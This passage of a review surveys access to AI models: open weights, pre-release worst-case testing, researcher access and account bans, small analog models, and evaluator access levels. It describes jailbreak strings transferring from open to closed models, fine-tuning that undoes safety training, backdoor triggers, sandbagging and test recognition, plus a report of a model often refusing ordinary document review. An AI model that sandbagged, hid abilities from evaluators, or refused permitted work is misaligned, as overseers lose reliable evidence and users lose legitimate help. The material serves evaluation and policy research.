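Eiras and colleagues' answer to the first claim is the weakest. They cite studies in which closed models usually showed fewer safety problems, and both kinds of safeguard can fail, but not necessarily equally often. Their last answer is stronger, because outside defences are worth improving whatever developers decide about weights. Eiras and colleagues want release to remain voluntary. They ask developers to be more open about training data, test models before release and carry out security audits. Among the 40 language models from 2019 to 2023 that they examined, the data and code for safety tests were public much less often than the weights.

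Eiras and colleagues defend downloadable weights for near- and mid-term models, while Seger and colleagues warn about more capable ones, so they disagree less than it first appears. But it is hard to tell which category a particular model belongs to. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. If developers built such models by scaling up existing methods, the models belong to the mid term but may carry risks that Eiras and colleagues reserved for the long term. If the models instead reflect a technical advance, the long term has begun and Eiras and colleagues' argument no longer covers them.

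### Expert judgement and government advice

In 2023, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, which presents a matrix of risk categories against levels of access to a model. IST based the matrix on six months of closed meetings with developers and researchers, a survey, interviews and its own research.

According to the matrix, four risks grow as access increases: malicious use, failure to comply with rules, the removal of people from decisions, and abilities that the developer did not foresee. The risk that competing developers cut corners on safety grows only at the highest levels of access, and only if the winner of the competition takes everything. The risk of reinforcing bias goes up and down as access increases. These differences support treating each risk separately.

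The matrix records what experts expected and does not measure harm. It also does not settle how much risk a particular release would add beyond that of existing tools, which is what Kapoor and colleagues want to know. Seger and two of her co-authors were among the contributors, so the matrix is not fully independent of the case for withholding models.

President Biden ordered a study of open weights in October 2023, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, asked for public comments the following February. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published that July, draws on 332 comments and two public events. It covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, and it assesses their marginal risks, meaning the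 risks added by making their weights widely available.

NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but did not rule out that restrictions could become appropriate. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds, and be ready to restrict access or take other measures if the risks grew. In a fact sheet on the report, NTIA (2024) limited its advice against restrictions to "currently available systems".

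NTIA acknowledged that, under this approach, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone has released the dangerous model, when a restriction can no longer remove copies people have already downloaded. Monitoring can still help the government prepare defences and decide whether to restrict the next model, but preventing the first harmful release requires testing the model beforehand.

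### Testing the worst case before release

An ordinary safety test may make an open-weight model look safer than it is, because it measures the model with its safeguards in place. Seger and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also consider how someone could fine-tune the model for misuse. In a worst-case test, the developer tries this itself by removing the refusals or training the model on dangerous tasks, then measures what the model can do.

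OpenAI assessed the risk of tampering with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. Zhang reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Other open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss-120b could add new biological capabilities, but still released it.

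The choice of baseline matters. On this test, gpt-oss added little compared with the other open models, but open models as a group had added a great deal compared with having no downloadable model that scored near expert level. A good score on such a test doesn't show that a beginner could do the work in a laboratory.

Worst-case tests have a more basic limit. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. After a release, outsiders can spend years on methods the developer had no time to try. Zhang proposes that developers at least specify in advance which attackers they have in mind, describing their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A test that assumes a beginner with a month to spare is little evidence of what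 a state laboratory could do. The scheme would make tests easier to compare, but developers would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

Developers also differ in how much they disclose. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. Outsiders therefore could not check whether Meta had followed the framework.

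### Proposals for tiers of openness

Several researchers want to replace the choice between open and closed with a scale. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open advanced models only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Their scheme would treat small models differently. Size is still a rough guide to capability, and some of the ten most downloaded text generators on Hugging Face in mid-2025 were about 400 times as large as others. The tiers Toh and Jain proposed in 2026 also depend on capability.

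Tiers shift the burden of proof to the developer. Kapoor and colleagues ask those who fear a release to show that it adds risk, while Özcan and colleagues ask the developer to show that it is safe. If Krueger is right about the tests, strictly requiring proof of safety could block every advanced model. A looser requirement needs an agreed level of acceptable risk. No common standard existed when Özcan and colleagues wrote, so one company could judge a model too dangerous to release while another released a similar one after little testing.

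### How far open models trail closed ones

NTIA recommended that the government measure how long open models take to match leading closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate from the research institute Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and Zhang cites a later Epoch AI estimate of six months to a year. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at about four months. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. These figures may rest on different tests, but they suggest that the gap has become short.

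When downloadable models lag closed ones by only a few months, restricting a closed model mainly delays access to its capabilities. If a company withholds a model with a new hacking skill in January, people may be able to download a similar one between May and August. The delay helps if defenders use the restricted model to find and fix flaws. It helps less with old equipment that nobody updates, or with biological threats, where defences such as vaccines and better screening can take much longer.

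The lag also affects how long restrictions remain useful. Once people can download an equally capable model, limits on the closed one no longer stop skilled attackers, though they may still stop people who lack the hardware or skill to run the open one. The limits also continue to hinder honest users. Hugging Face had this problem in 2026, when closed models' safeguards obstructed its investigation of a break-in.

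But the lag is an average of past behaviour and can change. Developers of open models may decide to withhold a dangerous one. Some also improve their models by distilling closed ones, so a company that restricts access to its model might slow its competitors down. If so, estimates based on models that were widely available would understate how long a restriction would delay them.

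## What access do independent researchers need, and what do they get?

Academics and civil-society groups study many models they did not help build. They choose their own questions and mostly start after release, unlike the evaluators whom developers commission to test a model beforehand. If they can download the weights, they need little more from the developer. With a closed model, they can do only what the company permits, which may rule out a study.

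### What different kinds of research require

In 2023, Bucknall and Trager investigated what access independent researchers need. They collected safety papers that five organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had published since 2020, and added relevant papers that cited them. For each of the resulting 66 papers, they recorded which models the team studied and what access it used. They also interviewed 12 researchers, who could describe dropped projects that a review of published papers would miss.

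Of the 37 papers from companies, 26 relied on models that the researchers or their employer had built, while ten of the 18 university papers used downloadable models and five used an API. The search started from AI companies' own publications, so these figures probably overstate how common inside access is.

The papers fall into four areas. Alignment research aims to make models more honest, helpful and considerate. Evaluation measures what models can do and how safely they behave. Interpretability research explains how models work internally, and robustness research makes them harder to attack or confuse. Bucknall and Trager matched these areas to five kinds of access.

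| Kind of access | What the researcher can do | Research that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send many prompts automatically, see the probability of each word, change how the model picks words | Nearly all; often sufficient for evaluation |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further with examples, rewards or a custom measure of error | Alignment and robustness, some evaluation |
| Inspecting | See weights, activations and gradients (the corrections that training would make to the weights) | Interpretability; gradients also for robustness |
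| Modifying | Change weights or activations while the model runs | Interpretability |
| Related material | Study training data, copies saved during training, sister models of other sizes and facts about the design | Alignment and evaluation |

Five of the 15 evaluation papers used only an API. None of the 19 alignment papers or the 25 interpretability papers did.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model writes weaker job references for women than for men. She writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the name, sends each pair a few thousand times and compares the adjectives. If the API returns probabilities, she can also check directly how likely the model was to write "brilliant" after each name. An ordinary paid account is enough for this. She can show that the bias exists and how large it is, but she can't tell whether it comes from the training data, later fine-tuning or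 a filter.

Another researcher wants to find where the model represents the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. He runs it on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and saves the activations at every layer. Then he runs it on the same sentence about the Colosseum, but replaces the values at one layer with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris", that layer was carrying information about the city. He can narrow down the location by repeating this for each layer and each word. To do this, he has to read and overwrite the model's internal values. Asking the model questions wouldn't be enough, because two models can compute identical answers in different ways.

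Some questions also require a particular model. Seven of the 12 interviewees mentioned abilities that appear only in large models. One example was variable binding, in which a user tells the model that *x* and *y* stand for certain words and then uses the letters in their place. GPT-4 did this easily, but the large downloadable models of the time did it poorly. It makes little sense to look for the mechanism behind a skill in a model that barely has it. Open models have since come much closer to closed ones, so this obstacle has probably shrunk for groups that can afford to run them.

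Missing information about a model can spoil a study even when access is good. One author attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the developer had not trained it that way. Eight interviewees complained about such gaps. Some welcomed a list OpenAI had just published that matched the models in its papers to the names in its API.

### A research interface

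Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build a "research API" with more functions than the commercial one. Researchers should be able to find out which model they are using, roughly how large it is and how the developer trained it. They should also be able to see output probabilities, choose how the model samples its words and fine-tune it with their own examples. The API should offer related models that differ in only one respect, such as size, and keep old versions available after new ones appear.

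The developer would give access to more sensitive functions only to people it has reason to trust, perhaps under confidentiality agreements. A board independent of the company's own research could judge the applications. But a scientist who learns a model's size under such an agreement may be unable to publish a result that depends on it.

The proposed research API does not let researchers inspect or modify a model's internals. Bucknall and Trager considered such access too sensitive and the methods that use it too immature. Someone with comprehensive access to activations could work out the weights approximately. The restriction is a sensible precaution, but it means that while the API would help with the bias study, the Eiffel Tower study would still need an open-weight model. Interviewees disagreed about whether a company could let outsiders probe a model's internals without revealing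 its weights or architecture.

A researcher could instead write code against a mock model with mock data and have the company run it on the real one. This protects the weights, but it suits a planned analysis better than exploratory work, in which each experiment depends on the previous result.

### Account bans and legal risk

Researchers who have enough technical access can still lose it because of their research. To test whether a chatbot will write hate speech or help with a crime, a researcher has to ask it to, and companies' terms of service usually forbid that. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Midjourney, for example, closed the accounts of researchers who were testing whether its image generator would reproduce copyrighted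 material, and gave no refund.

According to Longpre and colleagues, the fear of a ban affects even researchers who have never been banned. A suspended researcher may lose a tool needed for unrelated projects, so some researchers wait to see what others can do without being suspended, choose milder topics or share findings only with close contacts. The evidence comes from informal discussions among the 23 authors and their colleagues, who have direct experience but also an interest in the outcome. Nobody has counted the studies abandoned for this reason.

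The legal risk is harder to judge. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and allows companies to sue. The Mozilla-supported study *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) explains that the Supreme Court narrowed this law in 2021, when it held that people who may legitimately use a database don't break the law by using it for an improper purpose. Someone who gets a chatbot to produce forbidden text through their own account has therefore arguably broken only the terms of service. But this is still uncertain, and copyright law raises separate questions, especially for image generators. The Department of Justice has promised not to prosecute good-faith *security* research, but that promise may not cover a study of racist answers.

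Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two voluntary commitments. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws. A *technical safe harbour* would protect the researchers' accounts from suspension. The company could let universities or non-profit organisations decide which accounts qualify, or it could offer a proper appeal to people who lose theirs.

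The main objection is that a safety researcher and an attacker can send the same prompts. One remedy is for researchers to register their plans with the company in advance, so that it can check flagged activity against them, but this also warns the company about research that may embarrass it. If a university vouches for the researcher and takes responsibility for misuse, the company needs to know less about the research.

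A 2023 event suggests that letting researchers test models without being banned is technically feasible. Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied models for a large public testing session at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, through APIs that did not ban people for inappropriate prompts. The organisers kept the testing on secure laptops and set rules for reporting flaws. Protecting researchers who work from their own offices for months would be harder.

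### Changing models and the cost of testing

If the company updates the model halfway through the bias study, any difference between the early and late results could come from the update, and nobody else can repeat the first half. A fixed version of the model solves only part of this problem, because a hosted system also includes filters and hidden instructions that may change separately. OpenAI's DALL·E and Google's Gemini both added text to users' requests to make pictures of people more diverse, so anyone who measured diversity in those pictures was partly measuring the effect of the added text. When a hosted system refuses a request, an outsider often can't tell whether the model or a filter was responsible.

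In 2024, Google offered fixed versions of Gemini and announced when it would withdraw each one, and Cohere explained how users could check which version they had. Harrington and Vermeulen found that most of the developers they examined did less. They recommend that companies keep both models and filters stable and documented. This is reasonable for a research interface, but a company can't freeze the filters on its public product when it discovers a new attack. It could record when and how the filters changed, so researchers would at least know which results are comparable.

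A single conversation with a model costs almost nothing, but rigorous tests need many samples. A doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that experiments become "pretty expensive" without free credits, especially when the results have to be statistically significant. Researchers who use downloadable models avoid usage fees but must pay to host the largest ones.

### Who gets into the companies' programmes

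Harrington and Vermeulen used interviews and public documents to examine six developers of closed models. They updated their survey of the companies in August 2024, and took the information on suspended accounts from Longpre and colleagues.

| Developer | Subsidised API access for researchers | Explicit safe harbour for security research | Reported suspensions of public-interest researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
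| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | None listed | No | None reported |
| Cohere | Yes | No | None reported |
| Inflection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Midjourney | None listed | No | Yes |

Applicants to the subsidised programmes had to describe themselves and their research. Anthropic reviewed applications about every four weeks, and OpenAI every four to six. Successful applicants paid less to use the API but got no access to the model's internals. It was unclear whether any company's safe harbour for research on security flaws also covered research on harmful or biased outputs.

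American researchers could also apply to the National AI Research Resource, a public pilot scheme. OpenAI gave it $1.25 million in credits for work on safety, evaluation and social effects. Anthropic donated credits too, but not for research on model safety, although the company presents safety as its purpose.

The companies decided which researchers got access. OpenAI and Cohere listed the topics that interested them most, which may have steered applicants towards those topics. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped, and say that people without connections might never get a reply. Some of this could be due to a shortage of reviewers rather than an intention to exclude critics. Outsiders could not tell neglect from favouritism, because the companies did not have to give reasons for their decisions.

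No kind of access to a model would show researchers how people use it. Harrington and Vermeulen found that none of the six developers shared information about usage trends. Users' conversations are private, so researchers can't collect them as they might collect public social media posts. Harrington and Vermeulen suggest that users could donate their conversations, but people would probably hold back the embarrassing or malicious ones.

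Harrington and Vermeulen conclude that developers should not have the final say on access. They call for an independent body to vet researchers, distribute subsidised access and authorise deeper access through a special API or a secure environment. The review board that Liang and colleagues proposed in 2022 would only have advised developers, who could still refuse. Harrington and Vermeulen draw on the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets vetted researchers demand data from very large online platforms. A platform can refuse only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information. Two European groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, have used the Act to request data on how the public uses Microsoft's Copilot, which runs on GPT-4.

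An independent body would deal with favouritism better than another company programme. But it would need money, legal powers and experts, who are scarce and often work for the companies. Harrington and Vermeulen therefore suggest placing it within an existing institution, such as the US National Science Foundation or the EU's AI Office.

The companies' programmes have changed since then, mostly for computer security. A commenter on the mid-2026 essay *Model access for third-parties* pointed to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, to which organisations working in that field can apply. The commenter knew of no equivalent for people whose AI research triggers a model's safeguards.

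### Which models scientists use

Scientists prefer open models, as one would expect given how awkward closed ones are to work with. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, compiled a list of 1,629 foundation models and found 522,248 papers that cited them. They used a language model to classify 1.4 million citations, based on the surrounding sentences, by whether the scientists had merely mentioned the cited model, used it as it was or customised it, for example by fine-tuning. They then corrected for the classifier's mistakes, which would otherwise have inflated their estimates of adoption by 22% and of customisation by 124%.

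Since 2019, 78% of the models that scientists adopted had open weights, although only 48% of the models on the list had them. Scientists customised open models in 40% of cases and closed ones in 18%. But the use of closed models grew by 423% a year from 2020 to 2023, from a very low level, while the use of open ones grew by 24% a year. Much of the increase in closed models came from language models with more than 100 billion parameters.

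Scientists mostly use small and rather old models. Nearly three-quarters of the models they adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, while nearly three-quarters of the models built that year had more. The average new model was 6.9 times as large as the average model in scientific use. In 2015, by contrast, the average adopted model was 5.4 times as large as the average new one. In every field, the typical adopted model was at least three years old.

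This gap does not necessarily mean that researchers lacked access. Most of the adoptions were of vision models, and a biologist who wants to count cells in a photograph may not need a large chatbot. Trišović and colleagues also found that papers using larger models appeared in more prominent journals, and that a tenfold increase in model size was associated with 1.2 times as many citations after controlling for field and year. They call this suggestive. Well-funded laboratories can afford larger models and may attract more citations regardless of model size.

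The figures cover science as a whole, where the model is usually a tool, so they don't measure how often lack of access prevents research *on* models. They also exclude uses that scientists did not cite and most work in languages other than English. Still, the high rate of customisation among open models fits Bucknall and Trager's interviews, in which researchers said that much of their work depends on being able to change a model.

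### Would a growing gap weaken safety research?

Safety researchers may want to use a model as an assistant as well as study it. *Model access for third-parties* argues that employees of leading companies could soon have much better assistants than outsiders. Companies might keep their best models to themselves or delay their release by months. Outsiders might also face stricter safeguards, higher prices and tighter usage limits, and be unable to fine-tune the model for their own tasks.

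The argument depends on how much AI speeds up research. The essay uses a forecast in which the best internal model makes software research 2.8 times as fast in June 2028, while a model three months older makes it about twice as fast. By February 2029, the speedups are 84-fold for the best internal model and ninefold for one three months older. A delay that hardly matters today would then leave outside groups, which do much of the work on making AI safe, far behind. According to the essay, these figures probably exaggerate the gap for such groups, since AI may help less with their work than with software. The figures also assume that progress keeps accelerating, and without that acceleration the gap stays modest.

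One participant in the discussion objected that companies need to sell their best models to keep their revenue growing. The essay's author replied that a company might manage for a while with older models, private demonstrations to investors or government money, but thought an end to wide release was only plausible. Giving outsiders special access is also risky, because fine-tuning can reveal trade secrets and help people misuse a model. Another participant answered that companies will also want to protect themselves against their own staff, and could let outsiders use the secure tools they build for this.

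The essay predicted that safeguards would be a minor problem, but several replies contradicted this. One researcher called safeguards against hacking "a huge issue" for work on controlling untrustworthy models. Someone at Forethought, a research organisation, said that Anthropic's Fable model often refused to help review documents and think through strategy. These are a few personal accounts, though they come from the kind of people the essay is about.

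Personal contacts also seem to matter. One participant recalled that in 2023 outsiders could get access to a version of GPT-4 that had not yet been trained as an assistant just by messaging someone. In 2026 some participants thought that groups with special access should keep quiet about it so that companies would not face requests from everyone else, but others objected strongly. Keeping quiet might help the chosen groups, but it would make the favouritism that Longpre and colleagues describe harder to detect.

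### Small models as stand-ins

*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Martian, proposes that any company releasing a leading model be required to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% of the large model's parameters, use the same training data and learn from the large model's outputs by distillation. Anyone could download it under a permissive licence. Outside researchers could then examine a model closely related to the closed one without the company making the original available to download.

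Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of the cost of training the large model. This estimate looks too low. They acknowledge that with the same data, training cost should rise in proportion to size, which implies that the analog would cost 0.5% to 5% as much as the large model, or $500,000 to $5 million if the large model cost $100 million. They argue that the company can reuse its data and software, but this doesn't reduce the computing needed for training. A company that trains such models could afford even the higher figure.

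The proposal depends more on whether findings carry over from small models to large ones. In one experiment, researchers trained a model with half a billion parameters to misbehave when its input contained a trigger. They found a *steering vector*, a set of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations, and translated it for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. The translated vector reduced how often the trigger worked in these models from almost every time to less than 5% of the time. Another team moved steering vectors from models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

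These results are encouraging, but the larger models were at most eight times the size of the smaller ones, while under the proposal they would be 20 to 200 times the size. One of the paper's authors also led the experiment with the trigger. Using a steering vector on the closed model requires changing that model's activations, so only the developer could confirm that an outsider's discovery works there.

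Upadhyay and colleagues accept that some behaviour may appear only in the largest models and that research on transfer is at an early stage. An analog would be least useful for studying the abilities that Bucknall and Trager's interviewees could not investigate elsewhere.

Attacks may also carry over from an analog to its parent model. Strings of characters found using open models have already broken closed models' safeguards, and an analog trained on a closed model's data and outputs could be even more useful for preparing such attacks. The closer an analog is to its parent, the more useful it can be to both safety researchers and attackers. The proposal includes a security check before release and suggests output filters, but users could remove the filters.

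## What access do outside evaluators need before a model is released?

External evaluators test a model by agreement with its developer, often while the developer can still fix it or hold it back. METR, a non-profit, measures how well AI systems carry out substantial tasks on their own, and Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend. Governments also have evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which assessed 30 models in two years, according to Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026).

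Evaluators who find a dangerous ability give the developer useful information even if they had little access, but the less access they had, the weaker the evidence when they find nothing. Much of the research on evaluators' access is therefore about false negatives, cases in which a model has a dangerous ability and the test misses it.

### Why querying a model is not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the technical literature on finding faults in AI systems. As far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading closed models had relied mainly on black-box access, in which auditors send inputs and read the outputs.

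A model has far too many possible inputs for auditors to test them all, so they have to guess which ones matter. They often miss jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour). A developer that knows the test can also adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much, because its explanations often don't match how it reached them.

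White-box access lets auditors use a model's gradients to calculate which small change to an input would push the model towards failure. With black-box access, they have to search by trial and error. Gradients work especially well on image-recognition systems, because a pixel can change by a tiny amount. Attacks on language models need workarounds, such as using gradients to pick promising word substitutions, because words can't be changed gradually. Researchers have computed attack strings on open models and used them successfully against GPT-4 and Claude, so an auditor who can only query a closed model may be worse equipped than an attacker who has downloaded an open one.

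Auditors with access to a model's activations can change them directly, which sometimes triggers a failure that would be very hard to trigger through any input. They can also read the activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. A black-box auditor can only compare the model's answers to conservative and liberal users. An auditor with the activations can train a simple classifier to predict from them which kind of user the model is talking to. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information. This is stronger evidence than a set of harmless-looking answers, but it isn't proof, because the classifier may be poor.

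Auditors can fine-tune a model to look for abilities that safety training has hidden, because fine-tuning can undo that training. In several experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, a small number of harmful examples was enough to undo it. This test is most relevant if the weights might leak or if customers can fine-tune the model, but it can matter in other cases too, because a clever prompt can sometimes bring back the same abilities.

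Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box access", meaning the code, training data, documentation and results of internal tests. A developer may spend weeks or months finding the right settings for fine-tuning, and an auditor who isn't given them has to repeat that work. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual content, including images of child abuse, that others had overlooked. Auditors who know which tests the developer ran can spend their time on different ones.

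The review makes a good case that each kind of access allows tests that would otherwise be impossible. It doesn't measure how many more problems a white-box audit of a leading closed model would find, and much of its evidence comes from image systems and open models. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive and that handwritten prompts are among the most effective. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favorable to black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that black-box results reflect how the system behaves in practice, that the method works on any model, and that the developer runs less risk of a leak. It doesn't settle when auditors need more than black-box access.

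Later experiments on open models support Casper's side. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, cites studies from 2025 in which attacks on a model's internals helped uncover dangerous abilities that testing through inputs and outputs had missed. It also cites work by Taylor and colleagues on using activations to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Casper also co-authored the Charnock review, so the two reviews are not independent.

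### Model access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things evaluators need: access to the model, information about it, and enough time. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: queries to the model, to copies saved during training and to a version without refusals; visible reasoning; filters can be switched off | Grey-box: fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, output probabilities, choice of sampling method, the filters' responses | White-box: activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom measure of error, the filters themselves |
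| Information | Standing instructions, tools the model can use, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, performance of safeguards | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings for tools and sampling | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
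| Possible use | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the results |

AL1 gives evaluators much more access than an ordinary API account, which doesn't let a commercial customer switch off the filters or query a version of the model that was never trained to refuse. Charnock and colleagues classify ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues classify it as white-box. An evaluator's report should therefore name the methods used as well as the label.

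The three aspects affect each other. An evaluator with a few days can't read hundreds of pages of internal reports, so extra information helps little without extra time. Access to output probabilities can partly make up for a short test, because the evaluator then needs fewer samples for a reliable result. But one aspect can't fully replace another. For example, someone who has read the entire training dataset may still be unable to find a backdoor through queries.

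In practice, evaluators have often had less than AL1. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in 2025, though elsewhere they give the period as one week. That is at most about a quarter of the 20 business days. With so little time, evaluators mostly have to rely on existing tests and can't design new ones or rerun those that fail. Apollo had particular reason to want more time because it was concerned that the model might have shown low rates of deception because it recognised the tests.

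In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed model. They considered AL2 clearly feasible, because it was unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards could probably reduce any it did pose. Companies had also already provided several elements of AL2, though on separate occasions. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic had given British and American government evaluators several versions of their safety filters, along with the filters' scores and details of known weaknesses.

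### How a test can miss a dangerous skill

Suppose a new model can solve a difficult problem in making a biological weapon, but gets it right only once in 500 attempts. Evaluators with AL1 access take the version without refusals, switch off the filters and ask the question 100 times. There is an 82% chance that every answer will be wrong and they will conclude that the model lacks the skill. With 2,000 attempts, the chance of missing it falls to about 2%. But a full evaluation has many questions, and if each attempt involves hours of work with tools, the evaluators may not have time for 2,000 attempts at each question.

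With AL2 access, evaluators have two other ways to find it. If the correct answer is a short phrase, they can read off the probability the model assigns to it, without sampling answers until the phrase appears. They can also fine-tune the model on harmless problems of a similar kind. If its success rate then rises from 0.2% to 60%, the model probably had most of the knowledge already and needed training to use it. To check that the training examples didn't teach the skill from scratch, the evaluators could train a weaker model on the same examples and see whether it improves as much.

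Suppose the model scores badly because it recognises the test and gives wrong answers on purpose. Its visible reasoning might reveal this at AL1, and fine-tuning might overcome it, but neither is certain. With AL3 access, evaluators can record the model's activations while it answers easy questions honestly, and again while it follows an instruction to answer them wrongly. If its activations during the weapons test look like those from the deliberate mistakes, the low score is not trustworthy. The evaluators would still have to find out what the model can do, perhaps by altering its activations and running the test again.

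### "Appropriate" access in the European code

Companies can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and test methods. Where it suits the risk and the method, evaluators should also receive the standing instructions, training data, test sets and past results. They must check how well the safeguards work, including when someone is trying to break them. For monitoring after release, the company must offer the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, along with its reasoning.

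The Code recognises three standards for what is appropriate. "Best practice" means the methods that model providers generally accept as best for assessing and reducing severe risks. "The state of the art" goes beyond best practice to the forefront of research and technology, and "more innovative" methods go further. The Code doesn't specify which forms of model access meet each standard.

Charnock and colleagues match the three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, though they acknowledge that others may read the Code differently. Their interpretation rests partly on inference. For example, they reason that if evaluators must get a version with few safeguards after release, they should probably get one before release too, because the costs and security risks are similar. They also worked out current practice from what companies had published, so they may have missed confidential arrangements.

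The lowest standard, "best practice", is tied to accepted practice, so if most companies give evaluators little access, a company can meet it without changing much. However, Charnock and colleagues note that following best practice, or even the state of the art, doesn't necessarily satisfy the Code. The 20-day period is the clearest requirement, and the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell well short of it. AEF-1, a separate standard for external evaluations, is similarly vague about model access. It calls for "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever the evaluator is testing.

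### Security risks and safeguards

Companies have practical reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator could use a version of a model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack, or lose a document that explains how to defeat a filter. Output probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. An organisation that tests several companies' models may unintentionally pass know-how from one company to another.

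The report by Hurel and colleagues comes from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on three online workshops in late 2025 and consultations, with 39 experts in all, including staff of AI companies. The taskforce identified seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
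- accidental exposure of information
- compromised login details
- access that continues longer than it should

Someone might then use what they obtained as a weapon, which the taskforce treats as a possible result of the other risks. It gave a provisional severity rating to each combination of the seven risks and six types of access, which range from simple queries to use of the developer's computing infrastructure. It then proposed technical, procedural and contractual safeguards and assigned each to the developer, the evaluator or both. For example, evaluators should have access only to what they need and for a limited time, and both sides should plan as if someone will eventually break in.

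This is useful for planning, because a company can protect against a stolen password without refusing to share activations. But the ratings reflect expert judgement and do not measure how often evaluators leak anything. Google supported the project, and companies have an interest in how people see these risks. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely. Casper and colleagues suggest a company's own staff may be a greater risk, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

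The safeguards differ in how much trust they require and how well they work today. The simplest technical measure is an API for white-box analysis, which lets evaluators submit experiments while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer must decide which results are safe to return. Sharing a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm, but certain combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes about particular requests.

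Privacy-preserving tools could reduce the need for trust. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that runs a program without letting the computer's owner look inside. A company could load its model and an evaluator its test questions, and each would see only the agreed results. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A company could use one to prove that a published score came from a particular model while keeping the model secret. Charnock and colleagues judge that these tools still need to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate. Secure enclaves, for example, require all parties to be online at the same time. The tools are promising for narrow checks but not yet for weeks of open-ended testing on a leading model.

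On-site work is feasible now. Evaluators can use company computers, read documents in a special room and move around with an escort. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. Audit trails record which files evaluators opened and what they did, and their accounts can expire automatically when the work ends. Hosting evaluators takes up the time of company staff, who may be busy preparing the release. A company can appoint one person to coordinate an evaluation, but it would struggle to host dozens of teams this way.

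Contracts can forbid evaluators to disclose secrets and set out what happens if they do. In finance, laws and professional standards also bind auditors and limit conflicts of interest. AI evaluators have no equivalent laws or standards, so they rely on private agreements and their own rules. METR (2026) describes sorting its information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted even within the organisation.

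### What evaluators could see and publish

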